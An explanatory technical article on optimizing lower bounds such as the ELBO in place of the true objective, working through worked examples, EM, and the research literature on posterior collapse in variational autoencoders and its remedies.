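# Training on a bound instead of the target, and how models exploit the gap

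## What a bound is and how its gap can be exploited

Machine learning trains a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make a score as high as possible. Ideally that score is the *target*, the quantity the designer wants to improve, such as the probability that an image model gives to real photographs or the average reward that a game-playing agent earns. For many models the target takes too long to compute, so designers optimize a *surrogate*, a computable quantity used in its place. Some surrogates are bounds on the target. A *lower bound* provably never exceeds the target, and an *upper bound* provably never falls below it. The distance between the bound and the target at given parameters is the *gap*, or slack. A bound is *tight* where its gap is zero, and tighter than another where its gap is smaller.

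A lower bound guarantees that the target is at least as high as the bound, but the bound can rise either because the target rose or because the gap shrank while the target stayed the same or fell. The bound's value alone doesn't show which happened. A model "exploits" the gap when training finds parameters that score well on the bound without improving the target; the word doesn't imply that the model intends this. The problem occurs, with much the same arithmetic, in image generators, networks certified against tampered inputs, and language models trained by reinforcement learning.

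### Why the target is out of reach

Take log-probability first. A common way to model complicated data is to suppose that something unobserved produced it. This *latent variable*, written z, might be a short code for the pose and lighting of a face, or the reasoning text that precedes an answer. The model draws z from a *prior* p(z), its distribution before any data come in, and then draws the observation x from p(x|z). To find the probability of x, one has to add up every way in which x could have arisen:

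p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x|z), summed over all z

For continuous z the sum becomes an integral. The sum is easy to compute when z has two possible values, but the number of terms grows quickly. *Indirect Variational Inference* (Balke, Bonhomme and Lamadon, 2026) models people's earnings with one unobserved "persistent" component per year. If that component can take 100 levels each year, a single person has 10²⁰ possible histories over ten years.

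Estimating p(x) by drawing z from the prior many times and averaging p(x|z) tends to fail in high dimensions. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) explains that the values of z that make a particular observation likely hardly overlap with the values the prior usually produces, so almost every draw contributes almost nothing to the average. The *posterior* p(z|x), the distribution of the latent variable once x is known, would show which values of z to sample. But Bayes' rule gives the posterior as p(x,z)/p(x), where p(x,z) = p(z)p(x|z), so computing the posterior requires the unknown p(x), and computing p(x) would likewise be possible if the posterior were known.

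Expected reward is similarly hard to compute exactly. A *policy* is the distribution from which an agent or language model draws its actions or tokens (word fragments), and a *reward* is the number that scores the result. The expected reward is the sum of probability times reward over all possible results, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-token answers. Sampling works better here than for log-probability, because we can run the policy and average the rewards. But that average estimates the expected reward only for the policy that produced the samples, and training changes the policy at every step.

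Training can reuse old samples by reweighting them. An *importance weight* is the probability of a sample under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Averages that use these weights are correct in expectation, though a few very large weights can dominate the rest. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies the weight by the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action or answer scored than the average for its situation. Many of its surrogates combine these two numbers.

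### Deriving the evidence lower bound

Importance weights also lead to the standard bound on log-probability. Choose any distribution q(z|x) that is easy to sample from, and use it as a guess at the posterior; this is the *approximate posterior*. Draw z from q and compute the weight

w = p(x,z) / q(z|x)

As long as q covers every z that could have produced x, the average of w over many draws is exactly p(x). Training, though, needs the logarithm of p(x), and here *Jensen's inequality* comes in: because the logarithm curve bends downward, the average of the logs never exceeds the log of the average. Hence

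average of log w ≤ log(average of w) = log p(x)

The left-hand side is the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO ("evidence" is an old name for p(x)). Domke and Sheldon (2018) point out in *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* that the same argument gives a lower bound for any random quantity whose average is p(x), and that the bound is tight when the quantity varies little from draw to draw.

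Jensen's inequality proves that a gap exists without showing what it consists of. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, take a route that avoids the inequality and leaves the gap in plain view. Bayes' rule gives p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z|x) for every z. Take logs, then multiply and divide by q(z|x):

log p(x) = log [p(x,z)/q(z|x)] + log [q(z|x)/p(z|x)]

Now average both sides over z drawn from q. The left side contains no z and stays as it is. The first term on the right becomes the ELBO. The second becomes the *KL divergence* from q to the true posterior: the average, under one distribution, of the log of its ratio to another. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. So

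log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The gap is the error of the approximate posterior, no more and no less.

The ELBO can be written in two other ways. The first is the average of log p(x,z) under q plus the *entropy* of q, which is the average of −log q and is larger the more q spreads out. The second, which comes from splitting p(x,z) into p(x|z)p(z), is the average of log p(x|z) under q minus KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)). Its first term rewards codes from which the model can reproduce the data, and its KL term penalizes any difference between the approximate posterior and the prior.

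### The gradient of a bound

Kingma and Welling call maximizing the ELBO "two for one" because it approximately maximizes the probability of the data and also improves the approximate posterior. In *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015) describe the same equation as a forced trade-off between the two. They say the trade-off helps by steering the model toward representations whose posterior is easy to approximate, but also limits what the model can express.

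Both readings follow from one line of algebra. Write L(θ) for the target at parameters θ, B(θ) for the lower bound and G(θ) for the gap. Then B = L − G, and the gradients, the directions of steepest increase, obey

∇B = ∇L − ∇G

Each training step on the bound therefore combines a step on the target with a step toward parameters where the gap is smaller. The gap affects learning through how it varies with the parameters. If it is large but the same everywhere, ∇G is zero and the bound gives the same step as the target. If it is small on average but changes steeply, the second term can outweigh the first and reverse the step's direction.

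The identity does not depend on latent variables and holds for any lower bound. For an upper bound U, the sign of the gap changes, giving U = L + G, so a step that lowers U can lower the target L, the gap G, or both.

### When raising the bound must raise the target

In one situation the gap can do no harm. Suppose that the bound touches the target at the current parameters θ₀, so that G(θ₀) = 0, and that a training step finds new parameters θ₁ with a higher bound. Then

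L(θ₁) ≥ B(θ₁) > B(θ₀) = L(θ₀)

and the target has gone up. The first step holds because B is a lower bound, the last because the two touch. Since the gap cannot be negative, θ₀ is also a minimum of G, so for smooth functions ∇G vanishes there and the bound and the target have the same slope.

*Expectation-maximization* (EM), the classic algorithm for latent-variable models, works this way. The E-step sets q equal to the exact posterior at the current parameters, which closes the gap. The M-step holds q fixed and maximizes the bound over θ. Changing θ usually reopens the gap, and the next E-step closes it. Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, showed that both steps maximize the same function, which is the ELBO under another name.

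Wu and Lange (2010), in *The MM Alternative to EM*, treat EM as one member of a wider family of methods whose surrogates need not involve missing data. A surrogate only has to touch the target at the current point and lie below it elsewhere. They also note that each step only has to increase the surrogate, which helps when its exact maximum is hard to find. When they run EM on a toy problem with grouped waiting times, the log-likelihood (the log-probability of the data as a function of the parameters) rises from −3.010 to −1.346 in one step, then to −1.306 and −1.304. EM is guaranteed never to lower the log-likelihood, but it can still stop at a local peak.

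Now suppose that the bound is loose at the start, with gap g, and that training raises it by an amount d. The same chain of inequalities gives only

L(θ₁) ≥ L(θ₀) − g + d

If d exceeds g, the target must have risen. If d is smaller, the target may have fallen by as much as g − d, and only the floor, the level below which the target cannot lie, is certain to have risen. Most modern models are in this position because nobody can compute the exact posterior that EM needs. They restrict q to a convenient family, often bell curves with no correlations between them, and some gap remains even after the best fit.

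### A worked example with two values

A latent variable takes two values with probability 1/2 each, and there is one observation. Model A gives the observation probability 0.8 under the first value and 0.2 under the second. Model B ignores the latent variable and gives the observation probability 0.45 under either value. The approximate posterior is the prior, so it gives each value probability 1/2 regardless of the observation. All logarithms are natural.

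| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given first value of z | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Probability given second value of z | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the observation | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Log-probability (target) | −0.693 | −0.799 |
| Bound, with the prior as approximate posterior | −0.916 | −0.799 |
| Gap | 0.223 | 0 |
| Bound, with the exact posterior | −0.693 | −0.799 |

A is the better model by the target, but B is clearly better by the bound. The reason is the importance weights, which equal p(x|z) when q is the prior. In A the weight is 0.8 or 0.2, and the average of the two logs, ½ log 0.8 + ½ log 0.2 = −0.916, is well below the log of the average, log 0.5 = −0.693. In B the weight is always 0.45, so Jensen's inequality leaves no gap.

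Bayes' rule provides a separate way to calculate the gap. In model A, the observation makes the first value of z more likely, so the exact posterior is (0.8, 0.2), and the KL divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) is 0.223. Model B doesn't use its latent variable, so the observation carries no information about z. The posterior therefore equals the prior, which makes the approximation exact and the bound tight.

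Gradual training also raises the bound while making the model worse. Suppose training starts at A and moves both probabilities in a straight line toward B. If the whole distance counts as 1, the target at first falls at a rate of 0.10 and the gap shrinks at a rate of 0.51, so the bound rises at a rate of 0.41, as the gradient identity requires. The bound keeps rising and the target keeps falling until about three quarters of the way to B, where the bound peaks at −0.784 and the target is down to −0.770.

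Setting q to A's exact posterior, (0.8, 0.2), removes the reversal. A's bound rises to −0.693, equal to its target, and B's bound was already exact, so the two rankings agree. An EM step from A would not move to B either, because with q held at (0.8, 0.2), B's bound is −0.991, below A's. The reversal in the example comes from a q too restricted to match the posterior, rather than from the models themselves.

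### Three ways to go wrong

In the most obvious failure, training shrinks the gap instead of raising the target. The extreme form is posterior collapse, in which the approximate posterior equals the prior and the latent variable carries no information about the data. In milder forms, training produces biased parameters.

Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*, measured the bias in a model small enough to solve exactly. The model has two latent series and two time steps, and each observation is the sum of the two series plus noise. They drew more than 10,000 samples from it and compared the peak of the true likelihood with the peaks of several bounds. One parameter, whose true value is 0.9 in their main illustration, controls how strongly each latent value carries over to the next. Every approximation they tried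 gets looser as this parameter increases, so every bound peaks at too low a value of it.

Their result for the observation noise is odder, because the approximation with the largest gap can give the best estimate. One approximation keeps the links over time but drops those between the two series, and it overestimates the noise. Another keeps the links between the series but drops those over time, and it underestimates the noise. The *mean-field* approximation drops both kinds of link. It always has the largest gap of the three, but its two errors can offset each other. Turner and colleagues conclude that a good bound for learning is one whose gap depends as little as possible on the parameters, which may not be the tightest one.

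Crude approximations can still introduce large bias. In simulations of their larger earnings models, Balke and colleagues found that mean-field approximations performed poorly throughout, with substantial bias even in the simplest, fully Gaussian case. An approximate posterior with unrestricted correlations recovered the parameters of that case well, as expected, because the family then includes the true posterior and the gap can close everywhere. For harder models, they keep the biased estimator and correct its estimates by looking for the parameters whose simulated data would produce the same biased estimate as the real data. In their simulations, this brings the estimates close to the true values. The correction requires a model that one can simulate and refit repeatedly, and it helps only if the model is roughly right.

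A different failure comes from pushing a bound in the direction in which it guarantees nothing. Raising a lower bound raises the minimum value the target can take, but lowering it does not force the target down. For example, suppose the observation in the two-value models is undesirable and training should make it rarer. Moving from B to A lowers the bound from −0.799 to −0.916, which looks like success, but the true probability of the observation rises from 0.45 to 0.50. Pushing a probability down safely requires an upper bound. This mistake is easy to make when training uses the same formula to raise the probability of good answers and lower that of bad ones, because a lower bound gives a guarantee only for the good answers.

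The remaining failure is to treat an estimate or a heuristic as a bound. Sampling can cause this, because the inequality holds for the average over draws but not necessarily for each draw. In model A, the ELBO is the average of log 0.8 and log 0.2, but a single draw of the first value gives log 0.8 = −0.223, far above the true value of −0.693.

A formula can also stop being a bound when the condition it depends on fails. Wu and Lange describe an update rule for a family of count distributions and prove that it never lowers the likelihood if a certain function in the model has a concave logarithm. For the logarithmic distribution, that function has a convex logarithm, so the surrogate lies above the target instead of below it. When they applied the rule anyway, the log-likelihood fell from −15.47 to −24.33 at the first step. Their formula for the surrogate, evaluated at the same two points,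 rises from −15.47 to about +132. The log-likelihood later recovered and converged to −8.98. Wu and Lange conclude that losing the guarantee need not be a disaster, but that such an algorithm usually needs safeguards.

Turner and colleagues examine a popular shortcut that replaces the approximate posterior with a single best guess at the latent variable. This makes the KL term infinite, so the shortcut omits it, and the resulting objective is no longer a bound on the log-likelihood. The shortcut added no further error to the carry-over parameter, whose estimate exactly matched the mean-field one. It failed completely for the observation noise, whose true variance was 0.43. The latent values can fit the data perfectly, and shrinking the noise variance toward zero then sends the score to infinity.

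Clipped objectives in reinforcement learning are borderline cases. They are based on a proved bound on expected reward, but they clip the probability ratio to a fixed range that does not come from the proof. They may work very well in practice, but an increase in a clipped objective is only some empirical evidence about expected reward and does not guarantee a minimum for it.

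## Variational autoencoders that stop using their hidden code

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) consists of two neural networks trained together to maximize the ELBO. The *encoder* takes an observation x and outputs the approximate posterior q(z|x), usually a separate bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, for each dimension of the code z. The *decoder* takes a code and outputs p(x|z), a distribution over observations. In a training step, the encoder takes an example, the program draws a code from q, and the decoder computes the example's probability given that code. The program then updates both networks using the gradient of the ELBO. To generate a new observation, one draws a code from the prior and runs only the decoder.

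The ELBO's reconstruction term, the average of log p(x|z), rewards detail in the codes, and its KL term charges for it. If the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, each dimension costs

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The KL term is measured in *nats*, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 adds 0.82 nats to the KL term. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input adds nothing, but it is pure noise. In full posterior collapse every dimension is in this state, and in partial collapse some of them are.

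A VAE that ignores its hidden code may lose little or nothing if the goal is only a good log p(x), but it fails if the goal is to use the codes themselves, for instance to compare sentences by meaning.

### When a code costs more than it earns

Early image VAEs had weak decoders that predicted each pixel independently given the code z. Only the code could capture correlations between neighbouring pixels, so using it improved reconstruction by more than the KL penalty. Text models usually have an *autoregressive* decoder, which predicts each word from the earlier words as well as from z. Any distribution over sentences can be written as a product of next-word predictions that use only the earlier words, so a large enough decoder can match the data without z.

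Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, ran into this problem when they built the first well-known VAE for sentences. Under most settings, the KL term fell to zero in most training runs, leaving an ordinary language model. When they gradually raised the KL weight during training and randomly deleted some of the decoder's input words, the code carried a little information. On test data from the Penn Treebank, a standard text corpus, the VAE then had a negative ELBO of 101, with a reconstruction term of 99 and a KL term of 2. A plain language model had a negative log-likelihood of 100. The comparison slightly disadvantages the VAE, because 101 is only an upper bound on its negative log-likelihood, while 100 is exact.

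Bowman and colleagues also tried a decoder that sees no earlier words. With this decoder, the plain model's loss rose to 135, while the VAE reached 125 with a KL term of 15, so the code was useful when the decoder had no other way to get the information.

Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, explain this with an argument from data compression. Suppose a sender wants to transmit x to a receiver who has the same VAE. The sender draws a code z from q(z|x), transmits it at a cost of −log p(z), and then transmits x at a cost of −log p(x|z). This is wasteful, because many different codes would have served and the sender picked one at random. In *bits-back coding*, the sender picks the code with the bits of a second message instead of random numbers. The receiver decodes z and then x, runs the encoder on x, works out which choice the sender made, and so recovers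 the second message. That refund is worth the entropy of q on average, which leaves a net cost of

average of [log q(z|x) − log p(z) − log p(x|z)] = −ELBO = −log p(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

Averaged over the data, the first term on the right can't fall below the entropy of the data. The second term is the gap, which here penalizes an inexact encoder. If the decoder matches the data without z, the true posterior equals the prior, so the encoder can output the prior exactly and the gap is zero. A model that uses z incurs the penalty unless the encoder can represent its exact posterior, which it rarely can. So even perfect optimization of the ELBO would leave the code unused. The argument applies to any latent variable, including a reasoning text that precedes an answer.

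Compression software that uses bits-back coding produces files that are longer than ideal by exactly the KL divergence between the approximate and true posteriors. In *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding*, Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) use tighter bounds to build coders that remove this excess in the limit.

No real decoder matches its data perfectly, so using the code can improve log p(x), but it raises the ELBO only if that improvement is larger than the gap it opens. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, published results that allow this comparison for one case. They trained the same text model on the Yahoo corpus in two ways and evaluated both versions on held-out text, averaging over five runs. They estimated the true log-probability with 500 importance-weighted samples,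 which give a tighter bound than the ELBO.

| Yahoo corpus, held-out text | Standard training | Extra encoder updates |
|---|---|---|
| KL cost | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Negative ELBO (lower is better) | 329.1 | 329.8 |
| Estimated −log p(x) (lower is better) | 329.0 | 328.2 |
| Estimated gap | 0.1 | 1.6 |

The model that uses its code is better by 0.8 on the target and worse by 0.7 on the bound, so the reversal from the two-value example also occurs in a real model. These differences are small, but they are larger than the variation between runs, which was 0.1 to 0.2. But on Yelp reviews and on Omniglot (handwritten characters), the model with the more informative code did better on both measures.

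Chen and colleagues reasoned that whatever the decoder can predict by itself stays out of the code, so a designer can choose what the code stores by limiting the decoder's input. They limited an image decoder to a small window of nearby pixels, enough for texture but not for overall shape. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the code then held 19.2 bits per image, against 37.3 bits with a pixel-by-pixel decoder. On a second version of MNIST, the negative log-likelihood was 78.53 with the code and 87.55 for the same windowed decoder without it. This method can also leave out information people care about. In colour photographs, the code often lost part of the colour, probably because neighbouring pixels predict colour well. Chen and colleagues had to remove colour from the window to get it back into the code.

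### One ELBO value for a used and an unused code

In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) plot the two terms of the bound against each other. They call the KL term the *rate*, R, and the reconstruction error the *distortion*, D, so that −ELBO = D + R. The *mutual information* between x and z, which measures how much one reveals about the other, lies between H − D and R, where H is the entropy of the data.

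With unlimited networks, the best achievable combinations of rate R and distortion D form the straight line D + R = H. This line runs from R = 0, where the decoder models the data without using the code, to D = 0, where the code stores the complete example. The ELBO is the same everywhere on the line, so it can't be used to choose between these models. With real networks the line becomes a curve, and maximizing the ELBO selects the point where one more nat of rate reduces distortion by exactly one nat. The location of that point depends heavily on the architecture.

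In a toy experiment that shows the extreme case, Alemi and colleagues generated data from a hidden binary variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with each observation. A very flexible VAE trained on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but with a rate of only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model with a penalty for missing a target rate of 0.5 nats, it also matched the data, reached a rate of 0.4999 nats, and recovered the two hidden groups. Dozens of random starts gave essentially the same results. They chose the target using the true process, which nobody knows for real data, although they argue that a reasonable target is usually not hard to guess.

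On MNIST, one architecture trained with slightly different KL weights produced two models with nearly equal negative ELBOs, 80.6 and 80.3. The first had a rate (the KL term) of 0.0004 and a distortion (the reconstruction error) of 80.6. The second had a rate of 6.2 and a distortion of 74.1. The first model reconstructed an 8 as a 3, while the second generally preserved the digit and its stroke thickness. On Omniglot, 14 models had negative ELBOs below 91.2, and their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats.

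A tighter bound would not remove the ambiguity about how much information a model should put in its code and how much it should leave to the decoder. The exact log p(x) depends only on the model's distribution over x, so two models with the same distribution get the same score even if one of them ignores its code. Log-likelihood is therefore also a surrogate for someone who wants informative codes.

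### The dispute over the cause

The older explanation of collapse, as Kingma and Welling describe it, is that the decoder is still poor at the start of training, so codes improve reconstruction very little and the KL term pushes q to the prior. In their account, training then has trouble escaping this state. Later papers disagree about what creates the state or keeps training in it.

"Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders" (He et al., 2019) attributes the collapse to the encoder learning too slowly. The bound equals log p(x) minus the gap, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the decoder's true posterior. At the start of training, z and x are nearly independent under both distributions. Maximizing log p(x) then pushes the decoder to use z, which moves the true posterior away from the prior. If the encoder doesn't keep up, the gap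 widens, and the decoder can shrink it again by ignoring z. Eventually both the encoder's distribution and the true posterior return to the prior.

To watch this happen, they trained a text VAE on artificial sequences of ten words, using a one-dimensional code so that they could compute the true posterior numerically. They plotted the true posterior's mean against the encoder's mean for 500 examples. The points began at zero, spread out along the true-posterior axis while the encoder's means hardly moved, and then fell back to zero. When they updated the encoder many times before each decoder update, the points settled along the diagonal, where the two means agree. This is good evidence that lag can cause collapse, at least in a small model with a one-dimensional code.

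Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, studied a case in which the exact likelihood is available. Their linear decoder multiplies z by a matrix W, adds the data's mean, and adds noise of variance σ² to every coordinate. (This σ² is separate from the encoder's.) The model is *probabilistic PCA*, a statistical version of principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most.

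The ELBO for this model provably has no local maxima that the exact log-likelihood lacks. The proof has two cases. If the columns of W are at right angles, the true posterior has no correlations between dimensions, so the encoder can match it and the gap closes. If they are not, rotating the code space very slightly leaves the likelihood unchanged but lets the encoder fit better. The ELBO therefore rises, so the starting point can't have been a maximum.

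However, the likelihood itself can have collapsed maxima. Learning a code dimension raises the likelihood only if the data's variance along its direction exceeds σ². Fixing σ² too high makes the model treat real variation as noise and leave the dimension unused. On 1,000 MNIST images, Lucas and colleagues fixed σ² at the best value for 50 dimensions and then added more principal components. Past about 200 dimensions, the additions lowered the exact likelihood. If the model learns σ² along with W, these collapsed maxima become saddle points, which training can escape.

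Lucas and colleagues then trained deep, nonlinear VAEs with 200 code dimensions on MNIST. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL cost was below 0.01 for at least 99% of inputs. With σ² fixed at 10, 90% of dimensions collapsed, compared with 27% at 1 and 3% at 0.1. Learning σ² helped less than the linear theory suggests, since 74% still collapsed when it started at 10. Less collapse did not always mean a better model, since the best ELBO came from a setting in which 48% of dimensions had collapsed.

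In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of analysis with methods from statistical physics. They find that collapse sets in when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the data's most variable direction. Their experiments on several VAE architectures agreed well with this threshold. Checking a model against the threshold takes little compute, because one can calculate the eigenvalue before training anything.

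Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, argue that the linear case is too reassuring. They prove that adding an arbitrarily small nonlinearity to a linear decoder gives some datasets a collapsed local optimum, even though the model learns its noise variance and could reconstruct the data perfectly with other parameters. For deeper networks, they suspect that the autoencoder itself causes the collapse. When they trained ordinary autoencoders, with no KL term or random codes, on several image datasets, reconstruction error on the training data first fell and then rose as depth increased. The deeper networks could have represented everything the shallower ones did, so the optimizer must have got stuck.

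The best value of the noise variance equals the average squared reconstruction error, so a network that reconstructs badly learns a large variance. This reduces the weight of the reconstruction term relative to the KL term, which can lead to collapse. Dai and colleagues prove that above some finite variance, the fully collapsed solution scores better. Consistent with this, deeper VAEs on CelebA, a set of face photographs, had more code dimensions with variances close to the prior's.

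Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, analyze posterior collapse without considering optimization. They call a latent variable *non-identifiable* if p(x|z) has the same value for every z on the given data. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(z)p(x|z), so it equals the prior exactly when p(x|z) doesn't vary with z. Their theorem therefore holds for exact posteriors and doesn't depend on the ELBO.

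Their main example is a model with two clusters, fitted to data that also have two. With one set of parameters, each latent value corresponds to one cluster. With another, the flexible decoder produces the full two-cluster mixture from either latent value. Both sets maximize the exact likelihood, but the second has a collapsed posterior. They also sampled the posterior of a probabilistic PCA model with two latent dimensions, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which doesn't rely on a variational approximation. As they increased the noise, the posterior approached the prior, and by σ = 1.5 it had collapsed.

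The theorem nearly restates the definition of collapse and doesn't explain why training ends at such parameters, but it does suggest a remedy. Wang and colleagues built decoders that are *injective*, so different codes always give different output distributions. With a nine-layer model on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the share of active code dimensions rose from 0.1 to 1.0 and the test log-likelihood rose from −258.8 to −242.3. On Yahoo text, the share rose from 0.0 to 0.8, but the log-likelihood barely moved, from −519.7 to −519.5. These decoders also take much more computation to train. Injectivity requires only that the output distributions differ, so the differences can still be too small to matter.

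### Which collapses exploit the gap

These explanations are largely compatible because they concern different things: the path of training, the shape of the objective, and the model's ability to do without z. At a fully collapsed point, the prior, the true posterior and the approximate posterior coincide, so the gap is zero and the bound has the same slope as the target. If ELBO training stops at such a point, the exact log-likelihood therefore has zero slope there too. If the point is a local maximum of the likelihood, it is also a local maximum of the ELBO, because the ELBO equals the likelihood there and never exceeds it elsewhere. But a local maximum of the ELBO need not be a local maximum of the likelihood. The likelihood may rise in a direction where the gap grows faster, and then exact training could leave the point while ELBO training stays.

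| Form of collapse | Would training on the exact likelihood share it? |
|---|---|
| The data don't need some of the dimensions | Yes, and it is usually harmless |
| Someone fixed the decoder's noise too high | Yes; Lucas and colleagues show this for linear models |
| The decoder can match the data without z | It may or may not: the likelihood is indifferent, and the gap tips the ELBO toward collapse |
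| The code improves log p(x) by less than the gap it opens | No; this exploits the gap |
| The encoder lags and the decoder closes the gap by dropping z | No; this exploits the gap |
| A deep network gets stuck at poor reconstructions | Unsettled; plain autoencoders get stuck as well, so the gap is not the only cause |

The title of Lucas and colleagues' paper, "Don't Blame the ELBO!", is fair for linear models but too strong as general advice, because their theorem covers only the maxima of the objective. The lag that He and colleagues observed occurs during training with a nonlinear decoder.

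### What the remedies do to the objective

*KL annealing*, which Bowman and colleagues introduced for their text model, multiplies the KL term by a weight β that rises from 0 to 1 during training. At β = 0 the KL term has no effect and the model is an ordinary autoencoder. In their runs the KL term rose sharply at first, fell sharply as β increased, and then rose slowly. The weighted objective equals the ELBO plus (1 − β) times the KL term, so while β is below 1 the objective can exceed log p(x) and is not a lower bound on it. Once β reaches 1, the objective is the ordinary ELBO, so annealing changes where training on the ELBO starts but not which solution scores best under it.

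That may be why the results of annealing vary so much. Lucas and colleagues found that the posterior typically collapsed again once ordinary training resumed. On Yahoo, He and colleagues got a KL term of 0.0 when the KL weight rose over 30,000 steps and 4.3 when it rose over 100,000 steps. The slower run also had a better likelihood. Dai and colleagues expect annealing to fail in very deep networks, because the reconstructions stay poor whatever the weight is. *E-MoE* (2026) reports a recent failure in a language model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words. That earlier model has a Gaussian code, and its KL term fell to about 0.14 nats per token despite annealing. The paper's own model instead uses a discrete latent variable to select among specialized subnetworks. Its KL term settled at about 0.65 nats per token without annealing, and it also reconstructed better.

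Keeping β below 1 throughout training changes the best solution, because it reduces the penalty on each nat of code. Alemi and colleagues recommend this as a simple way to make strong decoders use their codes, but it can make the model much worse. With β = 0.2 on Yahoo, He and colleagues measured a KL term of 19.1 but a mutual information of only 3.3, and the estimated −log p(x) was 332.2, worse than the collapsed model's 329.0. The average KL term is the mutual information plus the mismatch between the prior and the codes' overall distribution, so most of the 19.1 was mismatch. This mismatch hurts the model because it generates from the prior.

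*Free bits* come from Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*. The method replaces the KL cost of each dimension, or group of dimensions, with

max(λ, KL cost)

Below the threshold λ, the KL penalty has zero gradient, so it doesn't push the dimension all the way to the prior. Unlike annealing, this keeps the objective a lower bound, because it never subtracts less than the true KL term. The objective equals the ELBO wherever all the KL terms exceed λ, and at a collapsed point it is lower by λ for every dimension or group.

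A floor on the KL term doesn't guarantee that the code carries information, though. An encoder that outputs μ = 1 and σ = 1 for every input has a KL of exactly 0.5 nats per dimension and conveys nothing about x. Free bits let the encoder add information without a penalty up to the floor, and training usually leads it to do so, but nothing in the formula requires this. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) therefore overstates the effect when it says that forcing dimensions to be active in a standard VAE necessarily improves reconstruction because the decoder is the only path from z to the output.

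The method worked well for Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*. They compress four tokens into one 128-dimensional vector, so that a language model can predict a vector at a time instead of a token. Some dimensions collapsed even though the KL weight was only 0.001, probably because they weren't needed. Without the KL term, a 10-dimensional vector had been enough to recover over 99.9% of tokens. Such collapse is usually harmless, but here it fed pure noise to the language model that had to predict the vectors, which made its training unstable. To prevent this, they set a KL floor of 0.5 nats per dimension. In the final autoencoder, which also used dropout, the encoder's standard deviations settled near 0.3, which alone implies a KL of at least 0.75 nats per dimension. Token accuracy stayed above 99.9%.

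*Extra encoder updates*, He and colleagues' remedy, change only the order of the training steps, not the objective. Before each decoder update, the encoder trains until the ELBO stops improving, in practice for roughly 30 to 100 steps. This resembles the E-step of EM. It closes the gap as far as the encoder can, which leaves less of it for the decoder to close by dropping z. The procedure returns to normal training once the mutual information stops rising, usually within five epochs (passes through the data). Total training took 2.2 to 3.7 times as long as for a standard VAE. Raising the encoder's learning rate instead did not work on Yelp. At two to six times the decoder's rate, the posterior still collapsed, and at eight times or more, the KL term exploded.

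The extra updates can't remove a gap that comes from the encoder's restricted family of distributions. On Yahoo, a gap of about 1.6 remained. The model that used its code had a worse ELBO than the collapsed one, so its better likelihood depended on training not reaching the collapsed solution.

Other recent work tries to detect collapse more precisely. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, define collapse for individual data points, because a model can use its code for some inputs but not others, which an average can hide. To counter it, they add a *latent reconstruction* loss, based on the fact that if a second function can recover z from the decoder's output, the decoder is injective, meaning it maps different codes to different outputs. This method has the same goal as Wang and colleagues' injective decoders but doesn't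 restrict the architecture. *λ-VAE* (2026) looks for an earlier sign of collapse, a growing split between dimensions whose posterior variance drifts toward the prior's value of 1 and dimensions that stay in use. It treats the split as both a symptom of collapse and a cause of further collapse, and tries to stop it by equalizing the variances.

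## Tightening the variational bound with more samples

The gap also distorts VAEs that do use their codes. The ELBO peaks at a different model from the log-likelihood, one whose posterior is easier to approximate, unless the gap is flat at the log-likelihood's peak.

One remedy is to tighten the bound, most simply by drawing more codes from the same encoder for each example. This usually gives better decoders, but with the standard gradient it makes the encoder harder to train.

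### Models that adapt to their encoders

*VAE Approximation Error* (Shekhovtsov, Schlesinger and Flach, 2021) works out which models have no gap. For a common image VAE, with independent bell curves for the code and equal noise on every pixel, this set is very small because the decoder's mean must be a linear function of the code. The model's distribution over images is then a single multivariate bell curve. Deeper networks don't enlarge the set. If the maximum-likelihood model lies outside it, the ELBO's optimum falls somewhere between that model and the set.

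A nonlinear VAE can still bring the gap close to zero if its encoder and decoder become nearly deterministic, so that each image has practically one code. Shekhovtsov and colleagues consider this an unnatural solution. For discrete variables, they prove that if the posterior probabilities stay away from zero, a model with a small gap must be close to the simple form.

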